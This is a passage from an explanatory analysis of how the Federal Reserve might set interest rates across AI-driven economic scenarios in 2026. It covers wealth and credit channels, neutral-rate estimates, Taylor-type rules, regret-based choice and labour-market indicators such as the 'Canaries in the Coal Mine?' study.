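| Unemployment | Dips, then stays near u* | Rises as companies adopt AI | Rises within a year |
| Inflation | Rises for a year or more, then falls | Rises, then falls, unless u* has risen | Falls slowly |
| Share prices | Rise early | Rise early, perhaps furthest | Fall first |

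#### The shared boom

Construction is only part of the early demand in the shared boom. Investors who expect higher profits bid up share prices, and shareholders spend some of the gain. Some participants at the July meeting thought this was already happening, particularly among higher-income households. Workers who expect better pay may also borrow more.

Inflation depends on how long the gap between demand and capacity lasts. If the capacity in the small example arrived a year later than assumed, the output gap at the end of the second year would be 2.0 percent instead of 1.2, and inflation would be 0.5 percentage points above the baseline instead of 0.3. A delay in connecting data centres to the electricity grid could have this effect even if AI advanced on schedule.

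#### The boom with job losses

The boom with job losses starts the same way, because companies still have to build the data centres. It differs once companies begin to replace people with AI. Suppose a company saves $60,000 a year by using AI instead of an employee who earned $80,000, and the employee's household cuts its spending by $30,000. The company's shareholders are richer, but they will probably spend only a little of the extra profit. Total spending falls unless the company invests the money or passes it on to customers through lower prices.

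With capacity rising and demand weakening, a standard model would predict falling inflation. This could be wrong if the people who lose their jobs can't do the jobs that are vacant, because an unemployed accountant, for example, does little to hold down an electrician's pay. Several participants in July described strong demand for electricians, machinists and engineers in work connected to the AI buildout, with notable increases in their wages.

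In a model, this means that u* has risen. Suppose unemployment reaches 5.5 percent. If u* is still 4.2 percent, unemployment is 1.3 points above it, and the coefficients in the small example imply that inflation falls by about 0.65 points. If u* has risen to 5.2 percent, inflation falls by only 0.15 points. Two economists who agree on growth and jobs but not on u* could therefore disagree about whether the FOMC should cut rates.

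FRB/US has a single labour market that does not distinguish accountants from electricians, so the user has to enter a higher u* by hand. The task-based model by Korinek and colleagues separates two broad kinds of worker but does not include inflation. The staff could take unemployment from a model like this and feed it into FRB/US, as long as both runs used the same growth assumptions.

#### The slump

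In a slump, share prices can fall in days, while companies take months to cancel projects and lay people off. Nearly complete data centres will probably still open, so capacity may keep growing for a while after demand starts to fall.

The FOMC had discussed this risk before Warsh presented it in public. In July, several participants discussed the possibility that AI would disappoint, causing share prices to fall and consumers to spend less. By October, almost all participants spoke about the risks if returns on AI investment disappointed investors, 中财网 reported.

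Shares were also expensive by one important measure, the extra return investors demand for holding them instead of safe bonds. The July minutes give a rough estimate of this by comparing companies' expected earnings with their share prices and adjusting for long-term interest rates. In recent history, it had been lower only during the internet boom.

### What a fall in share prices does to spending

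Economists usually estimate the first effect of a crash by multiplying together the value of the shares that households own, the percentage fall in price, and the spending lost for each dollar of wealth lost.

The Fed publishes the value of household shareholdings every quarter in its *Financial Accounts of the United States*. This example assumes a round $60 trillion for these holdings, including shares held through funds and pensions, and a GDP of $33 trillion. Neither is an official figure.

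Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021) estimate the last number at 3.2 cents a year in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*. They compared American counties where people own many shares with those where people own few. When the national stock market rose, employment and pay grew faster in the counties with more shareholdings, particularly in shops, restaurants and other businesses that serve local customers. The researchers then worked out how much extra spending would explain the difference. Comparing counties removes the effects of anything that affects the whole country at once, such as a change in interest rates.

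For a 30 percent fall in share prices:

$60 trillion × 0.30 × 0.032 = $576 billion a year, or about 1.7 percent of GDP

The next table repeats the sum for other values. The 58 percent fall is the one in the Fed's 2026 stress test.

| Spending lost, percent of GDP | 2 cents per dollar | 3.2 cents | 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares fall 20% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Shares fall 30% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
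| Shares fall 58% | 2.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

Households cut spending gradually, so the full effect would probably take a year or two to appear. Most of it might never occur if share prices recovered within a few months.

This calculation covers only consumer spending, and the Fed's scenario for a crash in 1999 went wrong partly because it also covered only that. Suppose companies had been spending 2 percent of GDP on AI equipment and buildings, a third of it on imports, and then halved that spending. Domestic production would fall by a further 0.7 percent of GDP, for a total of 2.4 percent. By the rule in the small example, unemployment would rise by 1.2 percentage points, from 4.1 to 5.3 percent. The estimate leaves out imported consumer goods, which would make the fall in production smaller, and further spending cuts by people who lose their jobs, which would make it larger.

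### The credit channel

Falling share prices do more damage if companies have borrowed heavily, because companies must pay their lenders on time even if their shareholders can wait for a recovery.

In an invented example, a data-centre company has $8 billion of debt at 6 percent interest. It earns $900 million a year before interest, which easily covers its $480 million interest bill. Then demand is weaker than expected, and earnings fall to $600 million. The company can still pay the interest, but when the debt comes due and it has to refinance, nervous lenders want 9 percent. Its interest bill rises to $720 million, which is more than it earns. The company defaults, its lenders take losses, and they become more cautious with borrowers who have nothing to do with AI.

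The amount of damage depends on who is owed the money, which is difficult to find out. In its Financial Stability Report, the Fed counted $3 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear as debt on technology companies' balance sheets, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). These commitments are leases, contracts and guarantees at seven companies, and they have grown faster than the companies' ordinary debt. For example, a company might promise to rent a data centre for fifteen years, and a developer might borrow against that promise to build it. If the developer fails, the lender loses money on a loan whose repayment depended on AI succeeding.

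The Fed's staff also warned in October about "circular" financing, 中财网 reported. A chip maker might invest in an AI company, which uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. The sales look like evidence of strong demand. But if the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

Members of an advisory panel told the New York Fed (2026) in May that private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, was playing a growing role in paying for data centres. They also distinguished the giant cloud companies, which have other businesses to fall back on, from companies that only do AI and need large amounts of capital to keep their place in the market. A fall in AI revenue that a cloud company would survive could therefore put an AI-only company out of business.

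Banks looked fairly strong, and a couple of participants in July called them a source of resilience. But banks also lend to the funds that lend to AI companies. International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026) reported that existing data may not capture this indirect exposure. According to the July minutes, hedge funds' borrowing was near a record high, and some life insurers were vulnerable to a broad decline in the quality of business loans.

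FRB/US does not model who lends to whom. A user can represent a credit crunch by widening the gap between the interest rates that companies and the government pay, but has to decide how much to widen it. Because so much of the lending is unobserved, that decision is largely guesswork, and it could easily matter more than the size of the fall in share prices.

However, if AI borrowing has pushed up government bond yields, a slump would bring them down and make mortgages cheaper. House-building could then recover while technology investment was falling.

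### Where the models are likely to go wrong

Warsh's speech left out inflation, and a scenario table that did the same would be misleading. In the earlier example, the slump lowers output by 2.4 percent, which reduces core inflation by about 0.6 percentage points, from 3.1 percent to 2.5 percent. The FOMC would then face unemployment above 5 percent with inflation still above its goal, but a table showing only growth and jobs would seem to justify a quick rate cut. Falling chip and electricity prices might lower inflation further, but the size of that effect is also an assumption.

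Assuming that the economy adjusts smoothly is a more technical error. In the table of spending losses, doubling the fall in share prices exactly doubles the loss. But the data-centre company pays its lenders in full at one level of earnings and defaults at a slightly lower one, and its default may cause others. Layoffs can also come in bursts if companies wait for a recession before replacing people with software. A model that spreads these changes evenly over eight quarters will tend to understate the worst quarter, and the Fed's past scenarios usually did understate large changes.

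Old relationships may also stop holding. The small example assumes that unemployment falls when output is strong, a rule that has worked reasonably well for decades. In Warsh's boom with job losses, the rule has the wrong sign because output grows quickly while unemployment rises. The user has to override the equation, so the unemployment result then comes more from the user's judgement than from the model.

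The effect of interest rates is uncertain for the same reason. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, argues that AI demand is "largely beyond the Fed's reach" and that the Fed could offset it only by nearly causing a recession among borrowers who respond to its rates, such as people with mortgages and car loans. If Donovan is right, an equation estimated from ordinary companies will overstate how much a rate rise slows the building of data centres. But a company that relies on borrowed money may respond more than a highly profitable cloud company, and Warsh said in October that investors were becoming "somewhat more discerning" about where they put their capital. The staff could run the shared boom twice, once with AI investment that responds normally to interest rates and once with investment that hardly responds. If inflation differed by half a percentage point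 between the runs, the committee would know that its rate decision depended on an equation nobody had yet been able to test.

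## Setting the interest rate across several scenarios

The FOMC votes on a single target range, so its members eventually have to choose one range based on several scenarios. Anna Paulson, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, took a first step toward this in March 2026, eight months before Warsh announced the staff's work. Paulson, a voting member of the committee that year, described three paths for productivity and attached an interest rate to each. She was speaking for herself, and no public source shows that the Board's staff use her numbers.

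### Three productivity scenarios and three neutral rates

In Paulson's low scenario, the recent improvement in productivity came mostly from adjustments that companies made after the pandemic, and growth in output per hour eventually returns to its 2010s pace. In the medium scenario, AI produces a surge that lasts three to five years. In the high scenario, AI raises productivity growth permanently. Output per hour had been growing by 2.6 percent a year for a couple of years, which could be the start of any of the three. Paulson did not say which was most likely and doubted that anyone knew.

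Each scenario implies a different neutral rate (r*), the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. Paulson's figures are nominal and describe the long run, when inflation is 2 percent. Subtracting 2 percentage points gives the real rates in the last column.

| Scenario | Long-run productivity growth | Nominal neutral rate | Real neutral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 to 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
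| Medium | About 2.25% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| High | Noticeably above 2.25% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

Faster growth raises r*, the interest rate that balances saving and borrowing, because it makes people want to borrow more and save less. Companies find more projects worth investing in, and households that expect higher incomes spend some of that income before they earn it.

Paulson took the three rates from the FOMC's long-run projections instead of calculating them from productivity. The lowest, 2.5 percent, was the median projection before the pandemic. The middle rate, 3.1 percent, was the median in March 2026, and the highest, 3.5 percent, was the top of the March range after leaving out the three highest projections. The rates are plausible, but they don't measure AI's effect on r*.

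A rough check suggests that Paulson's one-point spread in r* is reasonable. From the low scenario to the medium one, productivity growth rises by about one percentage point and r* by 0.6 points. Money and Banking gives the economists' median forecasts of productivity growth in 2050 as 2, 3 and 4 percent for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. At the same ratio, the two-point gap between the slow and rapid forecasts implies a spread in r* of 1.2 points, slightly more than Paulson's. In some textbook models, r* rises one for one with growth, which would make the spread two points.

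AI could also push r* down, as St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem (2026) explains in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*. If AI displaces workers, labour's share of income may fall and inequality may rise. Rich households save a larger share of their income, and the extra saving lowers r*. The boom with job losses could therefore have a lower neutral rate than the shared boom, even with the same growth.

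Paulson also found that forecasters outside the Fed disagreed widely about productivity but hardly at all about the long-run interest rate, while the range of FOMC participants' views on that rate had doubled since before the pandemic. This could affect how financial markets respond to news, because investors who hold much the same view of r* may all revise it at once if productivity surprises them.

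### From the neutral rate to a suggested rate

When inflation is too high, the FOMC wants the federal funds rate to be above neutral. A policy rule gives a figure for how far above. John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, proposed the best-known one in 1993:

federal funds rate = real r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

Inflation appears twice in the formula, so each extra point of inflation raises the suggested rate by 1.5 points. This is deliberate, because if the nominal rate rose only as much as inflation, the real rate would stay the same and borrowing would be no more expensive than before.

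For example, take core inflation of 3.2 percent, the staff's August estimate by the new method, and an output gap of zero. In Paulson's medium scenario the rule gives:

1.1 + 3.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 + 0 = 4.9 percent

In these illustrative calculations, which are not the Fed's, the low scenario gives a rate of 4.3 percent and the high scenario 5.3 percent. The actual range in October was 3.75 to 4 percent, below the rate in all three scenarios. Someone who trusted this rule but had no idea how AI would affect productivity would still have wanted a higher rate, and would have been unsure only about how much higher.

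Unemployment can change the direction as well. Suppose that in the medium scenario AI displaces workers and unemployment rises to 5.5 percent. If u* is still 4.2 percent, unemployment is 1.3 points too high. By the same rule as in the previous section, the output gap is twice as large, at −2.6 percent:

4.9 − 0.5 × 2.6 = 3.6 percent

But if u* has also risen to 5.5 percent, there is no gap and the rule still gives 4.9 percent. The same unemployment rate could therefore justify either a small cut from October's range or an increase of a full point. This 1.3-point difference is larger than the one between Paulson's low and high scenarios, so for the next few years the FOMC may learn more from studying displaced workers than from debating long-run productivity.

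Warsh's description of the boom with job losses leaves open whether u* would rise. He describes unemployment as above u*, which suggests that u* stays where it is, but one of the two causes he named is frictions, which economists usually treat as a reason for u* itself to rise.

Warsh doesn't want to set rates by formula. In his August speech at the Fed's annual symposium in Jackson Hole, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) said he wished something as simple as a Taylor rule were reliable, but that economists don't know enough yet and that the factors most relevant to policy change over time. He hopes to develop "more robust rules". The unemployment example supports his doubts, because the answer depends heavily on a number nobody can observe.

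### Combining the scenarios

The rule can still help by giving a separate rate for each of Warsh's scenarios. All the inputs in this table are invented except the r* values, which are Paulson's.

| | Shared boom | Boom with job losses | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real r* | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Inflation | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Unemployment above u* | 0 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Suggested federal funds rate | 5.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |

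The simplest way to choose one rate is to average the three by probability. With a 50 percent chance of the shared boom, 30 percent of the boom with job losses and 20 percent of the slump, the average is:

0.5 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 4.2 percent

With probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 percent, the resulting rate is 3.7 percent. The FOMC sets a range a quarter of a percentage point wide. The closest range to 4.2 percent is 4 to 4.25 percent, one step above October's, and the closest to 3.7 percent is 3.5 to 3.75 percent, one step below. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from the boom to the slump therefore turns a rate rise into a cut, and nobody can estimate the odds that precisely.

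A committee that distrusts the probabilities can ignore them and choose the rate that makes its worst possible mistake as small as possible. Economists call this minimizing the maximum regret, where regret is the extra damage a decision causes compared with the best decision for the scenario that happened. The next table assumes that damage grows with the square of the error, so a rate that is off by two percentage points does four times as much damage as one that is off by one.

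| Rate chosen | Regret in shared boom | Regret in boom with job losses | Regret in slump | Average (50/30/20) | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 0 | 1.00 | 6.25 | 1.55 | 6.25 |
| 4.2% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 2.89 | **0.91** | 2.89 |
| 3.75% | 1.56 | 0.06 | 1.56 | 1.11 | **1.56** |
| 2.5% | 6.25 | 2.25 | 0 | 3.80 | 6.25 |

The rate with the smallest worst regret is 3.75 percent, halfway between the highest and lowest of the three suggested rates. The boom with job losses doesn't affect it because that scenario's best rate lies between the other two. An extreme scenario can change the result greatly, however unlikely it is, so the regret method gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the most extreme scenario. Adding a depression that called for a rate of 0.5 percent would lower the result by one percentage point, to 2.75 percent. A 1 percent chance of that depression would lower the probability-weighted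 average by only about 0.04 points.

### When the average isn't enough

If damage is proportional to the square of the error, the committee needs only the average suggested rate. Suggested rates of 6, 4 and 0 percent, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, also average 4.2 percent, so the committee would vote for the same rate even though the future would be far more uncertain. A single forecast centred on the average would then work just as well as the scenarios for setting the rate.

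This stops being true if mistakes in one direction cost more. Suppose that a rate that is too high in the slump does three times as much damage as the same error elsewhere, perhaps because defaults spread and people who are out of work for years lose their skills. The slump then counts three times as heavily, and the best rate is:

(0.5 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 4.0 + 0.6 × 2.5) ÷ 1.4 = 3.7 percent

With the same probabilities, the best rate is 4.6 percent if setting the rate too low in the shared boom instead does three times as much damage, because people come to expect high inflation.

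FOMC members already argue this way. According to the minutes quoted in *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show* (Rogers, 2026), a few of those who favoured a quarter-point increase in October warned that more delay could let high inflation "become entrenched" or force a larger and more disruptive increase later. Paulson took a similar position in March. She would be comfortable waiting to see whether a surge in growth was inflationary if inflation were at 2 percent, but after years of inflation above 2 percent she would give more weight to the possibility that the economy was overheating.

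Scenarios also help if the committee will soon learn more. Suppose the rate is 3.9 percent and the rate that does best on average across the scenarios is 4.2 percent. By the measure in the regret table, waiting adds 0.09 to the average loss for each year of delay. If the committee raises the rate and the slump then arrives, it has to reverse the increase. Suppose the reversal unsettles lenders and adds 0.2 to the loss. With a 20 percent chance of a slump, the expected loss from a reversal is 0.04.

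If clear evidence will arrive in three months, the loss from waiting is about 0.02 and waiting is the better choice. If it will take two years, the loss is 0.18 and the committee should act now. Falling share prices would reveal the slump quickly, but Paulson expects it will take years to tell the productivity scenarios apart. Waiting therefore makes more sense as a precaution against a crash than as a way to learn how AI affects growth.

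### Brainard's case for smaller steps

Unlike in the examples so far, the FOMC doesn't know how strongly the economy responds to interest rates. AI may have made the response harder to predict, since the most profitable cloud companies might hardly react to a rate rise. In 1967 the Yale economist William Brainard worked out how a policymaker should act under this kind of uncertainty.

Suppose the committee wants to lower output by 1 percent to stop the economy overheating, and raising the rate by one point lowers output by 0.8 percent on average. If the committee were certain of this effect, it would raise the rate by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 points. Brainard's formula for the best change is:

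rate change = (average effect × desired change in output) ÷ (average effect² + standard deviation²)

The standard deviation measures how uncertain the effect is. If it is 0.4, the formula gives:

(0.8 × 1) ÷ (0.64 + 0.16) = 1.0 point

To see why the smaller step is better, suppose the true effect of a one-point rise is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.2 percent. A rise of 1.25 points then lowers output by either 0.5 or 1.5 percent, missing the 1 percent target by half a percentage point either way, so the average squared miss is 0.25. A rise of one point lowers output by 0.4 or 1.2 percent. This falls short of the target on average, but the average squared miss is only 0.20 because the smaller rise leaves output less uncertain. If the standard deviation of the effect were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the best step would be 0.625 points, half of the 1.25-point step.

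Money and Banking extends the argument to uncertainty about the state of the economy. A central bank that responds fully to a noisy estimate of the output gap is partly responding to the noise. The commentary points out that a common objection doesn't apply when rates are as high as they were in 2026. The objection is that a central bank should cut quickly when rates are near zero, because it has little room to cut and needs the largest effect it can get.

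Brainard's result has exceptions. The Swedish economist Ulf Söderström showed in 2002 that a central bank may do better to respond more strongly if it is unsure how persistent inflation is. This uncertainty worried the FOMC in autumn 2026. Small steps can also be temporary. Money and Banking argues that the committee should move "quickly and decisively" once the evidence distinguishes between the AI scenarios, and should tell the public in advance that it will.

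### A rule based on changes

Another approach is to use a rule that requires fewer unobservable numbers. Athanasios Orphanides and John Williams, now president of the New York Fed, studied such rules in the early 2000s. Estimates of u*, r* and the output gap have often been wrong for years at a time, and Orphanides and Williams found that underestimating those errors does much more harm than overestimating them. They recommended a "difference rule", which responds to changes in economic activity rather than its level.

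This is an illustrative version that the FOMC could apply once a year:

new rate = old rate + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) − change in unemployment

Suppose again that unemployment rises from 4.2 to 5.5 percent over a year, with inflation at 3.2 percent and the rate at 3.9 percent:

3.9 + 0.6 − 1.3 = 3.2 percent

Neither r* nor u* appears in the calculation. The Taylor rule gave 3.6 or 4.9 percent in the same situation, depending on u*.

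The following year, unemployment stays at 5.5 percent. If u* is still 4.2 percent, weak demand for workers should bring inflation down, and the rule will stop adding much to the rate. If u* has risen to 5.5 percent, inflation is likely to stay high, and the rule will raise the rate by about 0.6 points a year, to 3.8 percent and then 4.4. So the committee can correct its mistake without estimating u*, but it takes about three years to reach the 4.9 percent that the Taylor rule would have given with the right u*. In the meantime, the low rate could make inflation worse.

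The difference rule has a more serious weakness if it uses output instead of unemployment. The change in the output gap is actual growth minus growth in capacity, so the FOMC still needs to know how fast capacity is growing. Suppose AI raises capacity growth from 2 to 3 percent a year, GDP keeps pace, and the FOMC still believes capacity is growing at 2 percent. It will think the economy is overheating by another percentage point every year. With a coefficient of 0.5, both the difference rule and the Taylor rule will wrongly add half a percentage point to the interest rate each year, until falling inflation offsets it. Money and Banking calls the improvement "only partial" for this reason. In the shared boom, where AI changes the trend, a difference rule may not help much.

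### Does AI call for higher or lower rates?

Warsh earlier argued for lower rates because he expected AI to hold down inflation. In a late 2025 Wall Street Journal article, quoted by Axios, he called AI a "significant disinflationary force". The reasoning is that companies' costs fall when workers produce more per hour.

The r* argument points to higher rates. Musalem reconciles it with the argument for lower rates by considering how long the faster productivity growth lasts. If it is temporary, it mainly cuts costs, and the central bank can lower rates. If it is persistent, households and companies expect to be richer for many years and spend more now, which may raise costs and prices on balance. The central bank then has to raise its nominal rate in line with the higher r* to avoid higher inflation.

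This is a problem for the optimists, because in Warsh's shared boom AI keeps growth high by speeding up the search for new ideas, which is the persistent case. Larger lasting benefits from AI would strengthen the argument for a higher neutral rate.

The timing of AI's effects also matters, because building data centres adds to demand before it adds to capacity. In the previous section's example, AI raised inflation by 0.3 points and the output gap by 1.2 points after two years, then lowered both by the same amounts after five. The next table puts those figures into the Taylor rule and adds a rise in r* from Paulson's medium value to the high one.

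| Change in the suggested rate, in points | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| From inflation | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| From the output gap | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| From higher r* | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Total | +1.45 | −0.65 |

Both sides could therefore be right, a few years apart. But the lower rate after five years isn't guaranteed. If households spent more because they expected higher incomes, demand would catch up with capacity, and the negative figures would shrink or disappear.

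John Williams (2026) argues in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* that the effect of a change in productivity growth on interest rates and inflation depends largely on how soon people notice it. In simulations with the New York Fed's model, if everyone notices faster growth at once, real interest rates rise immediately and inflation falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If people notice gradually, as they have in the past, they at first treat the gain as a one-off. Inflation then stays lower for a sustained period, and real rates rise later.

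AI may not follow the gradual pattern in Williams's simulations, where productivity rises first and people notice afterwards. Investors in 2026 were already paying for productivity gains that hadn't yet appeared in the national figures. Musalem compares AI to a "news shock", in which people spend more today because they expect the economy to produce more in future. Williams also mentions simulations that the Board's staff prepared for the FOMC in February 2000, near the end of the internet boom. In those simulations, faster productivity growth raised demand more than supply at first, so real interest rates had to rise sooner than they would have without it.

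Musalem concludes that the Fed should restrain demand now and cut rates later if the productivity gains arrive and inflation pressures ease. He calls himself an optimist about AI, but says it would be risky to rely on future productivity to solve today's inflation problem. St. Louis Fed staff estimated only a 25 percent probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth in early 2026. The real interest rate was also below the FOMC's estimate of neutral. It was still below neutral after September's rate rise, at about 0.7 percent by the revised core measure, compared with Paulson's medium r* of 1.1 percent.

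In June, Axios reported similar views from several colleagues. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, was "bullish" but wanted more evidence that the gains would last. Governor Lisa Cook warned that AI investment could add to the price shocks from tariffs and the war with Iran. She noted that companies had announced about $1.5 trillion of data-centre plans.

Restraining demand now risks holding back growth that wouldn't have been inflationary, if AI is already raising the economy's capacity and the Fed's estimates haven't caught up. A related argument is that low interest rates encourage investment in technology, making the productivity boom more likely. Musalem accepts that interest rates can affect such investment, but thinks the argument relies on faith that the technology will raise productivity and that the Fed's rate matters much to the companies building it. If the public lost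 confidence in the 2 percent inflation goal, investors would demand higher long-term rates, which would hurt investment anyway. Musalem returned to the pros and cons in a later speech in São Paulo, *Monetary Policy and Productivity* (2026).

As chairman, Warsh has not used his AI argument to press for lower rates. He said in August that the Fed's "predominant focus right now should be on prices", and the committee raised the rate the next month.

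### The Greenspan precedent

People who want the Fed to be patient about AI often point to Alan Greenspan, who chaired it from 1987 to 2006. In the second half of the 1990s, the economy grew faster than economists using conventional models considered safe. According to Paulson, FOMC members expected at meeting after meeting that they would need to raise rates, but inflation never surged. She thinks holding the rate steady was the right decision because new technology had increased how much the economy could produce.

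She cautions that Greenspan faced the technology boom with inflation at about 2 percent and a public that trusted the Fed to keep it there. If the bet on productivity had gone wrong, his committee would have had time to correct it. The Fed had earned that trust in the 1980s, when Paul Volcker's committee brought inflation down but caused a severe recession. In March 2026, by contrast, inflation was 2.8 percent and had been above the goal for six years, and it rose further over the summer.

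It is less clear that the Fed has already lost this trust. Musalem said in May that long-term inflation expectations were drifting higher, but in August Warsh called medium-term expectations "well anchored". The Fed's September minutes also describe longer-term expectations as stable and consistent with the 2 percent goal. Warsh acknowledged that such measures tend to look strong until they suddenly weaken.

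Musalem adds that Greenspan's patience did not mean low interest rates. The committee kept the nominal rate above 5 percent while core consumer price inflation fell from about 3 percent toward 2 percent, so the real rate was above 3 percent. With core inflation of 3.2 percent, a real rate of 3 percent would require a federal funds rate of 6.2 percent, more than two points above the October 2026 range. Anyone who cites the 1990s as a reason not to raise rates further is therefore comparing today's policy with a much tighter one.

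Improving government finances, expanding trade, and a recession in Asia that lowered commodity prices also helped the economy in the 1990s. Musalem says such forces are now absent or working in the opposite direction. The FOMC did cut rates in 1998, but in response to a financial crisis that had spread from Asia to Russia and brought down the American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. It began raising them again less than a year later.

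Even then, the committee disagreed about what productivity meant for interest rates. Governor Larry Meyer and Richmond Fed President Al Broaddus emphasised that faster productivity growth would raise the real interest rate the economy needed. Musalem and Paulson make essentially the same argument for a higher r* in the case of AI.

### Have AI scenarios decided any vote?

No public record so far links an interest-rate vote in 2026 to an AI scenario. September's increase was the first since July 2023, and Rogers reports that the committee approved it 12–0. The members had different views about AI, so they evidently didn't need to agree on a scenario first. Warsh had said in August that his task forces' recommendations would "have no bearing" on current decisions, and the staff had only just begun work on the scenarios when he described them in November.

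AI came up in October as a cause of higher prices and as a risk to share prices, but the passages of the minutes that Rogers quotes explain the vote in terms of inflation and investors' expectations. Those who wanted a rise said that inflation was too high and that they saw few signs of it falling. Some participants thought that investors' expectations of rate increases in December and in 2027 were broadly in line with their own, and several of them said this made it less risky to wait. A few who supported holding the rate called the decision a "close call". On 18 November, futures prices implied a 92 percent chance of a quarter-point rise in December and an 8 percent chance of a half-point rise.

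Paulson has come closest to linking AI scenarios to interest-rate decisions. She said in March that the wide range of possibilities for AI "definitely plays a role" in how she thinks about monetary policy, though she did not say it had changed a vote.

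## Finding out which scenario is coming true

Before the FOMC can base a vote on an AI scenario, it needs evidence that the scenario is happening. Warsh has not said which figures the Board's staff will use to judge this. Daly (2026), in *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly on AI and the Economy*, said policymakers ask, for example, whether data centres are raising construction workers' pay and the price of metals, and whether productivity gains have begun. Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, the economists who write Money and Banking, propose that the committee choose its evidence in advance.

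### Choosing indicators before the data arrive

An indicator is a published figure that would move differently under different scenarios. The best ones also move early and need little revision. Choosing them beforehand helps, because there are so many economic statistics that anyone can later find one to support the scenario they already believed in.

The next table lists what some indicators would probably do in each of Warsh's scenarios. The entries are inferences, not Fed predictions.

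| | Shared boom | Boom with job losses | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours that use AI | Rises fast | Rises fast | Rises slowly |
| Industries that use AI heavily | Prices fall, sales rise | Prices fall, sales rise | Prices and sales both fall |
| Time it takes to find a job | Little change | Lengthens, even with many vacancies | Lengthens as vacancies disappear |
| Layoffs | Few | Rise gradually | Rise suddenly |
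| Output per hour | Rises late | Rises late | Little lasting gain |

The two booms differ only in the rows about finding and losing jobs, so the FOMC could not tell which boom it was in from better measures of AI use alone.

### Why the unemployment rate may reveal little

Unemployment was 4.2 percent in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected unemployment in 2030 to be only one percentage point higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. An ordinary downturn could easily add as much. Money and Banking concludes that the FOMC will have to decide long before the usual labour market figures show which scenario is happening.

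Even a clear rise in unemployment would be hard to interpret, because u* might have risen too. In *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel*, Cook (2026) warned of this in the case of a productivity boom.

Flows into and out of unemployment are more informative. Suppose that each month 1.5 percent of workers lose their jobs and 35 percent of the unemployed find one. Unemployment settles at:

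1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 35) = 4.1 percent

If only 28 percent of unemployed people find a job each month, unemployment settles at 5.1 percent. If the job-finding rate stays at 35 percent but 1.85 percent of workers lose their jobs each month, it settles at 5.0 percent. The unemployment rate is almost the same, but in the first case people take longer to find work and in the second companies lay off more workers.

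People also take longer to find jobs in an ordinary recession, so economists compare the flows with the number of vacancies. If employers have few vacancies, weak demand is the likely cause and a lower interest rate should help. If they have many, the unemployed may have the wrong skills or live in the wrong places, which suggests that u* has risen. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz recommend a method of this kind, developed by Regis Barnichon and Andrew Figura, because it uses observable data.

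Data on workers moving into and out of unemployment already provide some evidence. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Cleveland Fed article (Kaymak, 2026), reports that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. An occupation is "exposed" if AI could do many of its tasks. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing their jobs faster than others.

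### Are young workers in exposed jobs falling behind?

The best-known study of this question is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in 2025 and updated in August 2026. It uses records from the payroll processor ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms, and sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81 of what it would have been if it had kept pace, a shortfall of 19 percent. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. (The 13 percent in the original study came from a different calculation, so it isn't an earlier point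 in the same series.)

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help with their work.

This pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, but the study doesn't prove that AI caused it. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, and when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. That could mean graduates are struggling for some other reason, or that AI is particularly good at what universities teach. Employment in exposed and unexposed jobs also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the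 ADP data than in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such deterioration. They used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education. Unemployment in this group is usually highest from June to August, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers. Unemployment didn't spike in 2026, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

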